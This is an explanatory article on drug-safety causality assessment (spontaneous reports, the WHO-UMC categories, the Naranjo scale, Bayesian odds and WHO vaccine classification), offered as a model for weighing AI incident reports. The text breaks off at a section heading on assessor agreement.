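# Drug-safety causality assessment as a model for weighing AI incident reports

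## What is a spontaneous report, and why do drug regulators depend on it?

Pharmacovigilance is the detection, assessment, understanding and prevention of harm from medicines, mainly after they reach the market. Much of it relies on spontaneous reports, which are unsolicited accounts from patients, clinicians and others that a medicine may have hurt someone. Most of these reports arrive unchecked, and often the medicine did not cause the harm. Regulators have still built a working method on them since the 1960s. They judge single cases, screen the whole collection for unusual patterns, and test what they find against trials and population studies. Reports of harm from AI systems have similar problems, so this method may interest people who have to weigh them.

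An adverse event is any harm that follows the use of a drug, whatever its cause. It is called an adverse reaction if someone suspects or knows that the drug caused it.

### Why trials miss rare harms

Before a regulator approves a drug, its maker tests it in randomised controlled trials. These trials can miss harms because they are too small to detect very rare reactions, often exclude vulnerable patients, and do not always run long enough to reveal harms that take years to appear (Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues, 2026, *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance*).

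The problem of size has a simple formula. Suppose that n patients take a drug and none of them suffers a particular harm. If the true risk to each patient is p, the chance that one patient escapes is 1 − p, and the chance that all n escape is (1 − p)^n, provided that the patients are independent of one another. The largest risk that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no case at all is the solution of

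(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. So np ≈ 3, and the upper 95% limit on the risk is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch (1995) takes the rule from a 1983 paper by Hanley and recommends it for n above 30. Even at n = 20, it gives 15%, close to the exact figure of 14%.

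For 3,000 patients the limit is 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. If 3,000 people took a drug in trials and none had liver failure, the drug could still cause liver failure in up to one patient in 1,000. If two million people then took it, up to 2,000 could have liver failure. The true number may be zero; the rule only gives the highest rate that the trial cannot exclude. A statistics page at the University of York uses 0.025 in place of 0.05, as a two-sided 95% interval requires, which raises the limit to about 3.7/n, or roughly 1 in 810 for the same trial.

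If a reaction affects 1 patient in 10,000, a trial with 3,000 treated patients has about a 74% chance of showing no cases. A trial would need about 30,000 treated patients to have a 95% chance of showing at least one. Even then, a single case would be weak evidence that the drug caused it if the illness also occurs in people who never took the drug.

For his own example, Eypasch collected published series of keyhole appendix and gallbladder operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. The upper limit on the risk of either outcome ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the series. He called it premature or even irresponsible to recommend a technique based on one such series.

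Published papers omit some of the harm that investigators see in trials. *Why are there deadly drugs?* cites an assessment of trial reports in six leading medical journals. Of those reports, 27.1% gave no information on severe adverse events, and 47.4% gave none on patients who withdrew because of an adverse event.

### What makes a report valid, and where reports go

The Uppsala Monitoring Centre (2021), the Swedish organisation that runs the World Health Organization's global database of reports, lists four minimum requirements for a valid report under the international transmission format: an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected drug and an adverse reaction. These requirements are easy to meet, and none of them is evidence that the drug caused the reaction. A pharmacist's note that a particular woman of 60 fainted while taking a certain blood-pressure tablet would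 meet them, even without a dose, a date or a medical history.

Reporting on this scale grew out of the thalidomide disaster. Thalidomide was a sedative that caused severe malformations in the children of women who took it during pregnancy, and the link was discovered in 1961. The WHO set up its Programme for International Drug Monitoring in 1968, and the centre in Uppsala has carried out its work since 1978, as Dut (2026) recounts in *Governing AI for Pharmacovigilance in Low-Income Countries*. National authorities collect reports and send them to a shared database, VigiBase. Barrett and colleagues, who work at the Uppsala centre, say VigiBase held 44 million reports from 160 countries in January 2026. About 80% of its reports concern medicines and 20% vaccines, according to *VigiBase* (2026), a profile of the database.

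The mix of people who report varies considerably between systems. *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems* (Panajotovikj and Mestres, 2026) compared four databases, excluding reports on COVID-19 vaccines. Among VigiBase reports that named a type of reporter, consumers sent 41% and physicians 40%. In the database of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), consumers sent 53% and lawyers 2.5%, while in Japan's database physicians sent 70%. A surge of reports can therefore partly reflect who is reporting, not only what is happening to patients.

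Regulators collect these reports mainly to find signals. A signal is information that suggests a new or changed causal link strongly enough to deserve investigation. Barrett and colleagues state that individual case reports remain the main source of signals once a drug is on the market. Cost is part of the reason. *Evaluation of the safety profile of rotavirus vaccines* states that spontaneous systems provide the most information for the lowest maintenance cost and can reveal unexpected patterns, but cannot establish causation. Doctors can report anything that seems odd, whereas a trial or population study usually starts with a list of outcomes to measure.

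### What the reports lack

The most basic gap in spontaneous reports is that they don't show exposure, meaning how many patients took the drug and for how long. Without this denominator, an analyst cannot turn 200 reports of liver injury into a risk. Alorfi, Aldabbagh and colleagues acknowledge in *Global pharmacovigilance overview of adverse drug reactions associated with propofol* that, for this reason, they cannot estimate how often reactions to propofol, an intravenous anaesthetic, occur or how its risks compare with those of other drugs.

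Sales or prescription figures can stand in for exposure, but they do not remove the difficulty. *Why are there deadly drugs?* notes that serious reactions reported to the FDA rose 2.6-fold between 1998 and 2005, four times faster than outpatient prescriptions. Prescriptions may have become more harmful, or a larger share of reactions may have been reported. In Ghana, annual reports rose from 13 per million people in 2012 to 126 in 2018, according to *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Buabeng, Dsane-Aidoo and colleagues, 2023). Growth in the reporting system is a far more likely explanation than medicines there becoming ten times more dangerous in six years.

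Reports also come without a control group. Each one describes a person who took the drug and fell ill, and the reporter cannot know whether that person would have fallen ill anyway. If a disease strikes 12 in every 100,000 people each year and a million people take a drug for one month, about ten of them will develop the disease in that month by coincidence. This could lead to ten accurate reports, each with the illness following the drug, even though the drug caused none of the cases. Regulators have two partial remedies. Observed-to-expected analysis compares the number of reported cases with the number that coincidence would produce among the drug's users. Disproportionality analysis checks whether a drug-event pair appears more often than expected from the rest of the database.

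Reports also need to be verified. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre warns in *How to understand data on side effects* that analysis often finds no link between the medicine and the reported effect. Even the number of cases is not always clear, because two clinicians may report the same patient, a follow-up letter may be entered as a new case, or several companies may each submit the same case from a journal article. Panajotovikj and Mestres counted 42.4 million VigiBase reports at the end of 2025 and 39.5 million after removing duplicates; for the FDA's database, the count fell from 26.3 million to 20.3 million.

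Those corrected totals are estimates too, because the available software flags some reports that aren't duplicates and misses some that are. When Barrett and colleagues tested their new duplicate detector for VigiBase, only 54% of the pairs of drug reports it flagged were true duplicates, and it found between 40% and 86% of the known duplicates, depending on the test set. It still performed better than a method the centre had used for over a decade. Vaccination campaigns make duplicates especially hard to identify, because many similar people receive the same product within days of one another and their reports can look alike without being copies.

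The last gap is completeness. Dedefo, Kassie and colleagues (2025), in *Completeness of spontaneously reported adverse drug reactions in 4 databases*, examined 290,079 reports on three classes of diabetes medicine, filed between 2014 and 2023. They checked whether reporters had filled in every field that each public database offered and that bears on causation:

| Database | Fields checked | Reports with every field filled in |
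|---|---|---|
| Canada | 7 | 30% |
| United States (FDA) | 7 | 30% |
| United Kingdom | 5 | 40% |
| Denmark | 5 | 51% |

The British and Danish figures look better partly because fewer fields had to be filled in. Half the reports in the FDA data lacked the date of the event, and without it an assessor may not be able to tell whether the harm came after the drug. Serious reports were generally more complete than others, except in Canada. The public files omit details that the regulators hold, including the time between taking the drug and falling ill, so an official assessor may have more information than these figures suggest.

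The Uppsala centre's completeness score gives heavy weight to that interval, the time to onset. According to Dedefo and colleagues, a complete report scores 1, and a missing time to onset halves the score. A missing age, sex, outcome or reason for treatment multiplies it by 0.7. The centre regards a report as well documented only if it scores above 0.8, so any one of these omissions disqualifies it.

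### How much harm goes unreported

All of these gaps concern reports that someone sent, but most reactions are never reported. The standard figure comes from a 2006 systematic review by Hazell and Shakir, which pooled 37 studies from 12 countries and found a median under-reporting rate of 94%. The studies measured under-reporting by comparing spontaneous reports with the number of reactions researchers expected from more intensive monitoring in hospitals or general practices. Writers sometimes misquote the result. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, for instance, describes under-reporting as being "as high as 94%", but 94% is the median, so half of the studies found a rate at least that high.

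The evidence is mixed on whether doctors report the most serious reactions more reliably. The same review article describes a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin detaches. Of 674 episodes over six years, the national programme had received reports of only 4%, or about 27. At a single Australian centre, by contrast, 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions had a report on file. Some of the underreporting is due to unfamiliarity with the process. *Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Ethiopia* (Hailu and Mohammed, 2020) found that about a third of health professionals there did not know how to report.

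*Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) refined earlier measurement of underreporting by comparing spontaneous reports per 10,000 daily doses sold with reactions per 10,000 daily doses used in an active surveillance study.

The system is still useful despite a loss of this size. Suppose again that a reaction strikes 1 patient in 10,000 and that two million people take the drug. There will be about 200 cases. If clinicians and patients report 6% of them, the regulator receives about 12 reports of a harm that a trial of 3,000 patients would probably have missed. But the regulator cannot work out the number of cases from the number of reports, because reporting rates vary too much. Twelve reports would represent 300 cases at the Canadian reporting rate and about 17 at the Australian one.

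### Individual and general causation

Asking whether a drug caused a harm can mean asking whether it did so in a particular case (individual causation) or whether it can cause that kind of harm at all (general causation).

Penicillin shows how the answers can differ. It can cause anaphylaxis, a sudden and dangerous allergic reaction. The link is so well known that Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *The use of the WHO-UMC system for standardised case causality assessment* gives anaphylaxis after penicillin as an example of a reaction specific enough for a confident judgement, provided that the timing fits and there is no other likely explanation. Suppose a man with a known peanut allergy has taken penicillin for four days without trouble, then eats a dish containing peanuts and collapses within minutes. The answer to the general question is still yes, but penicillin very probably did not cause his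 collapse.

If a drug certainly caused a harm in one patient, it can cause that harm. But a drug that can cause a harm may not have caused it in a particular patient, and showing that it didn't in one case doesn't show that it never does. Neither knowing that a drug can cause a harm nor knowing whether it did so in one patient tells us how often the harm occurs. That requires a denominator, such as the number of patients who took the drug.

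Assessors grade how likely it is that the drug caused the reaction in an individual case, using labels such as "probable" or "possible". This causality grade applies to the case, not to the hazard as a whole. The two observations that help assessors most are dechallenge, which means stopping the drug to see whether the reaction subsides, and rechallenge, which means giving it again to see whether the reaction returns. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre notes that rechallenge is rarely ethical, that diagnostic tests are usually lacking, and that few reactions are specific to one drug. Most cases therefore fall between "certain" and "unlikely".

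### AI incident reports

An AI incident is an event in which someone alleges or finds that an AI system contributed to harm, and some definitions also include near misses. An AI incident report is an account of such an event, whether from a user, a journalist or the developer. These reports have gaps similar to those in spontaneous drug reports, for similar reasons. The reporter sees one bad outcome but doesn't know how many conversations or journeys ended well, and can't know what would have happened to the same person without the system. The reporter often lacks the system's logs too, and nobody can say how many comparable events went unreported.

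## How does an assessor judge whether a drug caused one patient's reaction?

An assessor with a single report has to judge causation from what the reporter wrote down: when the patient took the drug, when the symptoms began, what else could explain them, and what happened after the patient stopped taking the drug. Experienced clinicians who judge by instinct often disagree, so pharmacologists have tried to make the reasoning explicit through verbal categories, a points score and a calculation of odds.

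### The WHO-UMC categories

The Uppsala Monitoring Centre developed its six categories with the national centres that send it reports. An assessor chooses the category whose criteria the report reasonably meets.

| Category | Timing | Other explanations | After stopping the drug | Further criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible | Disease or other drugs cannot explain the event | Response makes pharmacological or pathological sense | The event is specific enough to be definitive; satisfactory rechallenge, if necessary |
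| Probable / likely | Reasonable | Disease or other drugs are unlikely causes | Response is clinically reasonable | No rechallenge needed |
| Possible | Reasonable | Disease or other drugs could also explain the event | Information may be missing or unclear | None |
| Unlikely | Makes a link improbable, though not impossible | Disease or other drugs offer plausible explanations | No criterion | None |
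| Conditional / unclassified | No criterion | No criterion | No criterion | A proper assessment needs more data, or someone is already examining them |
| Unassessable / unclassifiable | No criterion | No criterion | No criterion | Information is insufficient or contradictory, and nobody can add to it or verify it |

To be rated "certain", an event must be an objective and specific disorder or a recognised pharmacological phenomenon, such as grey baby syndrome, a dangerous collapse in newborns who receive the antibiotic chloramphenicol. The "probable" category has no such requirement. Ordinary tiredness would normally stay at "probable", even if it lifts when a patient stops a tablet and comes back when she restarts it (rechallenge). An assessor can rate an event "certain" without rechallenge if the rest of the evidence is already convincing.

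The two categories also differ subtly in wording. "Plausible" timing means that the details give a positive argument for blaming the drug, while "reasonable" timing covers anything that is not unreasonable. The same distinction applies to the patient's response to stopping the drug.

A case drops from "probable" to "possible" if another explanation is equally likely, or if nobody knows what happened after the patient stopped the drug. It drops to "unlikely" if the timing is improbable or another explanation is better. The centre's guidance on "unlikely" is inconsistent, because its table of criteria lists improbable timing and a plausible alternative together, while its commentary joins them with "and/or". If the timing fits but another cause is much likelier, the case is "unlikely" under the commentary but "possible" under a strict reading of the table.

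Because most reports fall in the middle categories, the centre advises assessors to start with "possible" or "probable", check the report against the criteria, and move up or down one category at a time until one fits.

"Conditional" and "unassessable" describe the state of the file. Suppose a report names a drug and a woman with jaundice but gives no dates. The case is "conditional" while the assessor waits for the doctor's reply. If the doctor answers that the jaundice came before the first tablet, the case becomes "unlikely". If the doctor never answers, it becomes "unassessable". An assessor who filed the undated report under "unlikely" would treat missing information as evidence that the drug did not cause the jaundice. Half of the American reports on diabetes medicines lack the date of the event, so this mistake could lead assessors to rule out a drug as the cause simply because its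 reports were incomplete.

The separation is incomplete, because documentation also affects the other grades. "Possible" covers both a well-documented case in which another diagnosis could explain the reaction and a case with no obvious alternative diagnosis in which the notes end on the day the patient stopped the drug. More information might raise the second case to "probable" but not the first, and a reader who sees only the grade cannot tell which case it describes.

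The system gives little weight to what is already known about a drug, because the centre is mainly looking for unrecognised reactions. Even the first report of a reaction can therefore be graded "probable". The centre says that grading can sort reports and reduce disagreement, but cannot prove that the drug caused the reaction or measure how much it contributed.

### The Naranjo scale

With a points score, assessors rely less on their own interpretation of words like "reasonable". The best-known one comes from Naranjo, Busto and colleagues (1981), in *A method for estimating the probability of adverse drug reactions*. The assessor answers ten questions and adds up the points.

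| Question | Yes | No | Do not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Do conclusive reports of this reaction already exist? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Did the event begin after the patient received the drug? | +2 | −1 | 0 |
| 3. Did it improve after the patient stopped the drug or received a specific antagonist? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Did it return when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 | 0 |
| 5. Could some other cause have produced the reaction by itself? | −1 | +2 | 0 |
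| 6. Did it return when the patient took a placebo? | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| 7. Did tests find toxic concentrations of the drug in blood or other fluids? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 8. Did it worsen at a higher dose or ease at a lower one? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 9. Had the patient reacted similarly to this drug or a similar one before? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10. Did objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 | 0 |

A total of 9 or more means "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful". Totals can range from −4 to +13.

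Few patients score near the maximum. Placebo tests belong to clinical trials, rechallenge is rarely ethical, and many patients have no drug level, change of dose or earlier exposure on record. That leaves questions 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10, which together give at most 7 points, so an ordinary case with the highest-scoring answer to each is "probable". An event that merely began after the first dose scores 2 points, which makes it "possible" if every other answer is "do not know".

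Changing the answer to question 5 from "yes" to "no" adds three points, the most any one question can change the total. Naranjo and colleagues found that question 5 caused the most disagreement between their assessors. They also advised using the raw score where possible, because nobody had shown that drug reactions fall into four separate classes.

LiverTox, the US National Institutes of Health's reference work on liver injury from drugs, reproduces the scale with instructions for each question. An assessor may answer "no" to question 5 only if a systematic and complete search has excluded other causes. If the search was incomplete or inconclusive, the answer is "do not know". For question 4, an assessor may answer "yes" and give the two points without any rechallenge if the link between the drug and the reaction is well known and giving the drug again would be clinically or ethically wrong.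 A patient's score can therefore rise by two points because of other people's cases, on top of the point that question 1 already gives for them.

### A worked case: psychosis during tuberculosis treatment

*Cycloserine-Induced Psychosis in a Multidrug-Resistant Tuberculosis Patient in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia* (Hariri, 2026) lists every item of a Naranjo assessment, so a reader can check each answer. The patient was a 27-year-old soldier with no psychiatric history. About three and a half months into treatment for drug-resistant tuberculosis, he became fearful, heard knocking from the roof, and began to believe that his family was monitoring him through his phone. He was taking cycloserine, an antibiotic that doctors have linked to psychosis since its earliest use. He was also taking linezolid, moxifloxacin and gabapentin, which can affect the nervous system. Blood tests, a drug screen and brain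 scans showed nothing unusual.

A psychiatrist started olanzapine, an antipsychotic, and raised the dose in steps over the following weeks. The patient reported an improvement of 15% to 20%. The infectious disease team then stopped cycloserine. Two days later, his psychotic symptoms had reportedly resolved, and his score on the Brief Psychiatric Rating Scale, which runs from 18 to 126, had fallen to 25 from 52 at his first psychiatric visit.

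| Question | Hariri's answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Earlier reports | Yes, psychosis is a well-described effect of cycloserine | +1 |
| 2. Began after the drug | Yes, about three and a half months after treatment began | +2 |
| 3. Improved on stopping | Yes, though with olanzapine running at the same time | +1 |
| 4. Returned on rechallenge | Not done | 0 |
| 5. Other possible causes | Yes, other drugs in the regimen | −1 |
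| 6. Returned on placebo | Not done | 0 |
| 7. Toxic concentration | Not measured | 0 |
| 8. Varied with dose | Not assessed | 0 |
| 9. Earlier similar reaction | Unknown | 0 |
| 10. Objective evidence | Yes, mental examination and rating scale | +1 |
| Total | Possible | 4 |

The case report's abstract gives the total as 5 and the rating as "possible", but the items add up to 4, and a total of 5 would be "probable".

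Hariri points out that answering "no" to question 5 would raise the total to 7, or "probable". Only the assessor's view of the other drugs would have changed, not the facts about the patient. Answering "do not know" would also be enough, because it would give 5 points, the minimum for "probable". The case report could support that answer. It says that the other drugs "cannot be excluded", which sounds close to an inconclusive search, and an inconclusive search counts as "do not know" under the LiverTox instructions.

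Question 3 is also open to argument. The rating of 52 dates from about four weeks before the rating of 25, and the patient took olanzapine throughout. Nobody rated him on the day he stopped cycloserine. The 27-point fall therefore covers the whole course of antipsychotic treatment as well as the two days without cycloserine, and he had been taking the full 10 mg dose of olanzapine for only about a week. An assessor could fairly answer "do not know", which would bring Hariri's total down to 3.

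Another assessor could keep Hariri's other answers but use the exception for well-known links to answer "yes" to question 4, which would make the total 6. Also answering "no" to question 5 would raise it to 9 and make the case "definite", but that answer would be hard to defend because nobody excluded the other drugs. Even without it, the total can range from 3 to 6 with no new facts and no obviously unreasonable answers.

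Naranjo and colleagues recommend scoring each suspected drug separately and treating the one with the highest score as the likeliest cause. Hariri did not publish a score for moxifloxacin, but we can work out a rough one. Its class of antibiotics has a recognised link with psychosis (+1), the symptoms began after the patient started it (+2), other causes exist (−1), and the psychiatrist observed the symptoms (+1). Hariri does not know whether the patient stopped taking it, so question 3 scores 0. The total is 3, one less than cycloserine's. The difference is cycloserine's point for question 3, which olanzapine makes doubtful.

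The case would also be "possible" under the WHO-UMC categories, since other drugs could explain the psychosis and the response to stopping cycloserine is unclear. Hariri similarly concludes that the course is consistent with a contribution from cycloserine but does not prove it.

### Working with odds

An assessor can instead directly estimate the probability that the drug caused the reaction. Lane, Hutchinson and colleagues, including Naranjo, set out how to do this in *A Bayesian Approach to Causality Assessment* (1986), using Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability given new evidence.

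An assessor counts a drug as having caused an event if the event would not have happened as and when it did without the drug. This includes interactions, in which the event required both the drug and the patient's illness. The assessor then lists every possible cause, including an unknown one, defined so that exactly one of them can be correct.

Odds are the probability that the drug caused the event divided by the probability that it did not. Odds of 3 correspond to a probability of 3/4. The method starts from the odds for a typical patient and multiplies them by one factor for each kind of evidence in the case:

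posterior odds = prior odds × LR(history) × LR(timing) × LR(characteristics) × LR(dechallenge) × LR(rechallenge)

Each LR is a likelihood ratio: the probability of seeing that evidence if the drug caused the event, divided by the probability of seeing it if something else did. Evidence equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged. The assessor takes the factors in chronological order and judges each one given those before it, to avoid counting the same information twice.

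The prior odds come from rates in groups of patients. Suppose that the event occurs at rate I₁ among patients who take the drug and at rate I₀ among otherwise similar patients who don't. The drug then accounts for I₁ − I₀ of the events among its users, and other causes account for I₀. This gives

prior odds = (I₁ − I₀) / I₀.

The prior odds bring general causation into the judgement of a single patient. If the drug doubles the rate of the event, the prior odds are 1, so before looking at any details the assessor should think it as likely as not that the drug caused a given user's event. If the drug does not raise the rate, the prior odds are 0, and the odds will stay at 0 whatever the details of the case.

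Lane and colleagues give the example of a 17-month-old boy who attended day care and caught a respiratory infection. His doctor prescribed the antibiotic amoxicillin for his ears. He had three watery stools within 24 hours. The diarrhoea lasted throughout the ten-day course and cleared within two days of its end. The drug could have caused it, but so could the original infection or an unrelated stomach bug.

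They cite a hospital study in which 130 of 1,320 children developed diarrhoea within two days of starting amoxicillin, so 10% is a fair figure for I₁. The remaining numbers here are invented for illustration. If 4% of similar children would have had diarrhoea without the drug, the prior odds are (10 − 4)/4, or 1.5, which is a probability of 60%.

| Evidence | Probability if amoxicillin caused the diarrhoea | Probability if something else did | Likelihood ratio |
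|---|---|---|---|
| History: attends day care, where stomach infections spread | 30% | 60% | 0.5 |
| Timing: began within a day of the first dose | 40% | 20% | 2 |
| Characteristics: watery stools | Equal | Equal | 1 |
| Dechallenge: cleared within two days of stopping | 80% | 20% | 4 |
| Rechallenge: not done | No evidence | No evidence | 1 |

The posterior odds are 1.5 × 0.5 × 2 × 1 × 4 × 1 = 6, so the probability that amoxicillin caused the diarrhoea is 6/7, or about 86%.

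On the Naranjo scale the boy would score 3, or "possible". He gets one point for earlier reports, two for timing and one for improving after he stopped, and loses one for the other possible causes. His mother described the diarrhoea by telephone, so he gets nothing for objective evidence. Now suppose that diarrhoea without the drug is rarer or more common than 4%, and everything else stays the same:

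| Rate without the drug | Prior odds | Posterior odds | Probability that the drug caused it | Naranjo score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 36 | 97% | 3 |
| 4% | 1.5 | 6 | 86% | 3 |
| 8% | 0.25 | 1 | 50% | 3 |

The score stays at 3 because the Naranjo scale does not account for how often the reaction occurs without the drug. Question 5 covers only whether another cause exists, and for diarrhoea in a toddler the answer will always be yes.

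Adding points would give the same result as Bayes' theorem if the score started from the logarithm of the prior odds and each answer added the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. But the Naranjo points are the same for every drug and every reaction. Improvement after stopping the drug adds one point whether the illness normally lasts for years or would have cleared within days anyway. If it would have cleared within days, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the improvement should add almost nothing. For the soldier in Jeddah, the ratio for dechallenge also moves towards 1, because an antipsychotic could have produced the same recovery.

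The score loses even more detail about timing. Question 2 gives two points to any event that begins after the first dose, whether an hour or a year later. Hariri cites a Beijing cohort in which psychiatric reactions to cycloserine began after a median of eight weeks (range one to 36). An assessor working with odds could compare this patient's onset at three and a half months with that distribution and with the timing of psychosis from other causes. Hariri also cites studies in which roughly 4% to 9% of patients on cycloserine had psychiatric reactions. Those figures help estimate I₁, but calculating the prior odds also requires the rate without cycloserine, which the case report doesn't give.

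Fixed points also limit how much any single finding can count. A finding that almost never occurs unless the drug is responsible can have a likelihood ratio in the thousands and outweigh all the other evidence, but no answer on the Naranjo scale adds more than two points. The scale also leaves out some relevant facts. The soldier's sister reportedly had similar symptoms during her own tuberculosis treatment, and they cleared when she stopped it. Hariri rightly left her out of the score because Question 9 covers only the patient's own past. An assessor using odds could include her reaction under history, although the factor would be close to 1 because nobody knows whether she took cycloserine.

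An assessor can divide the probability among several suspected drugs. The assessor first calculates the odds for each drug as though it were the only suspect, then divides each drug's odds by 1 plus the sum of the others' odds to get its overall odds. In another invented example, cycloserine has odds of 6 on its own, and linezolid and moxifloxacin have odds of 1 each. The overall odds for cycloserine are then 6/(1 + 1 + 1) = 2, a probability of 67%. Separate Naranjo scores would rank the drugs, but cycloserine's score would not fall if the other two drugs became more credible suspects.

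Hardly anyone has the data for all these probabilities. Lane and colleagues address this with the theory of Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician who defined a person's probability for a claim as the price at which that person would either buy or sell a ticket worth $1 if the claim is true. An assessor can therefore have a probability without a table of frequencies, but the assessor's probabilities must be consistent with each other. Someone who gives a 25% chance that a reaction will recur within a day of rechallenge, and also a 25% chance that it won't, would sell the two tickets for 25 cents each and be certain to pay out $1.

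They also recommend repeating the calculation with the lowest and highest plausible values for an uncertain number, as the table of background rates does above. The assessor needs to look up a more precise value only if the result changes a lot.

This is a good reply to the complaint that the numbers are meaningless, but it doesn't make them accurate. An assessor can be consistent and still be wrong, and Lane and colleagues accept that their method cannot guarantee the quality of the judgements that go into it. Nobody will ever know for certain whether amoxicillin caused this boy's diarrhoea, but most of the inputs are predictions that researchers can check against data from later patients, such as how often diarrhoea occurs with and without the drug and how soon it begins.

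The method's proponents say it meets five of their six criteria for causality assessment, at least in principle. It fails on repeatability, because two assessors may break the same case into different questions. They hoped to fix this with standard versions for particular drugs and diseases. Such tools exist, including a spreadsheet, but *Causality, Severity, Preventability and Predictability Assessments Scales for Adverse Drug Reactions*, a review, describes the calculations as complex and cumbersome. An assessor with many reports to review can answer ten questions far more quickly than estimate ten probabilities.

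### Vaccines: "Can it?" before "Did it?"

Background rates matter especially with vaccines. Health services vaccinate whole age groups of healthy infants, at ages when many underlying diseases first appear, so some children will fall ill soon after a dose by coincidence. WHO's *Causality assessment of an adverse event following immunization (AEFI)* (2019) therefore requires assessors to consult the population evidence before they classify an individual case.

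WHO calls the population question "Can it?" and the individual question "Did it?". Epidemiologists answer "Can it?" by studying whether the event is more common after vaccination than its background rate would predict, whether different studies agree, and whether the link makes biological sense. If a vaccine clearly can cause the event, it may have done so in a particular child, but the population evidence doesn't settle that. Strong evidence that the vaccine doesn't cause the event counts against it being the cause in that child. If the population evidence gives no clear answer, there will often be no clear answer for the individual case either.

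The assessment of a single case has four steps.

1. The assessor checks eligibility. Investigators must have finished their work, the vaccination must have come before the event, and the patient must have a valid diagnosis that meets a standard definition. The assessor then writes down one question, such as whether vaccine B caused this child's low platelet count. Each vaccine and each diagnosis needs its own assessment, and so does each patient in a cluster.
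2. The assessor completes a checklist, answering "yes", "no", "unknown" or "not applicable", and explains every "yes". It begins with strong evidence for another cause. It then covers known links with the vaccine, its quality, errors in giving it and stress about the injection, and whether the event fell within the period of raised risk. After that come published evidence against a link and other factors, such as the background rate and the patient's earlier illnesses.
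3. An algorithm combines the answers to show which way the evidence points.
4. The assessor places the case in one of the classes below.

| Class | Meaning | Example from the WHO manual |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Reaction to the vaccine product | Low platelets after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, in about 1 in 22,300 doses |
| A2 | Reaction to a quality defect | Lübeck, 1929: 72 of 252 infants died after a live human tuberculosis strain contaminated their vaccine |
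| A3 | Error in handling or giving the vaccine | An abscess after an unsterile injection |
| A4 | Stress response to vaccination | Melbourne, 2007: 26 of 720 schoolgirls fell ill within two hours, with dizziness, fainting and other symptoms |
| B1 | Indeterminate: the timing fits, but evidence of causation is insufficient | No single case given |
| B2 | Indeterminate: some evidence points towards the vaccine and some away from it | No single case given |
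| C | Coincidence | A British teenager's death after HPV vaccination, which a post-mortem traced to a tumour in her chest |

The four A classes all mean that the vaccination led to the harm, but they also record how, which "certain" and "probable" do not. Only A1 cases are evidence about the vaccine as designed. The remedy also depends on the class, such as a recall for a contaminated batch or training after the use of a dirty needle.

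WHO's vaccine criteria are also more exact about timing than the Naranjo scale. Oral polio vaccine contains live virus, and every million doses cause about 1 to 2.9 cases of the paralysis the vaccine is meant to prevent. WHO attributes a vaccinated person's paralysis to the vaccine only if it began between 4 and 40 days after the dose. On the Naranjo scale, paralysis on day 2 or day 90 would earn the same two points as paralysis on day 20.

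A laboratory result can sometimes settle a single case. Japan's Urabe strain of mumps vaccine virus could cause meningitis, and doctors suspected a combined vaccine containing it in at least 311 meningitis cases among 630,157 recipients. Laboratories isolated the vaccine virus from the spinal fluid of 96 of those patients, which WHO treats as definitive proof. Such a finding can have a very large likelihood ratio, but few drugs leave this kind of trace.

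Like the Uppsala centre, WHO distinguishes missing information from evidence against the product, but it makes finer distinctions. A case is "ineligible" if the assessor cannot begin, for instance because nobody recorded which vaccine the child received. It is "unclassifiable" if the assessor begins and then finds that a key fact is missing. It is "indeterminate" if the assessor has adequate information about the patient, but the findings conflict or science has not settled whether the vaccine can cause the reaction. WHO tells countries to store even ineligible cases because similar reports may arrive later.

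Starting from population evidence is a disadvantage when a reaction is new. If nobody has studied the reaction, "Can it?" has no clear answer, so the first cases will tend to be classed as B1 however convincing the patients' histories are. Under the WHO-UMC criteria, which give little weight to previous knowledge, some of the same histories could be rated "probable". The vaccine method is better at preventing a product from being blamed for coincidences, but the drug method makes a new reaction noticeable sooner.

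WHO's safeguard is to return to the population question when unresolved cases accumulate. The trials of RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea in infants, had found no statistically significant serious harm before the United States licensed it in 1998. Some vaccinated infants then developed intussusception, a bowel obstruction, and at first nobody could tell whether the vaccine was responsible. Investigators compared risks and found that the vaccine made intussusception more likely, and in October 1999 the US advisory committee on immunisation withdrew its recommendation.

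## Do assessors agree, and are their grades right?

The same facts could give the soldier in Jeddah a Naranjo score anywhere from 3 to 6, so two careful assessors could put his case in different categories. Researchers measure how often this happens by having several assessors grade the same cases separately.

Studies of assessor agreement usually report Cohen's kappa, which is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). Chance agreement is how often two assessors would match if each assigned their usual mix of grades at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

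If two assessors agree on 80% of cases and chance would produce 50%, kappa is 0.6. If most cases get the same grade, chance alone might produce 75%, and the same 80% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.2. By a common convention, values from 0.21 to 0.40 are "fair", from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". Researchers with more than two assessors use extended versions of kappa that differ slightly, so small differences in kappa between studies mean little.

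### How closely assessors agree

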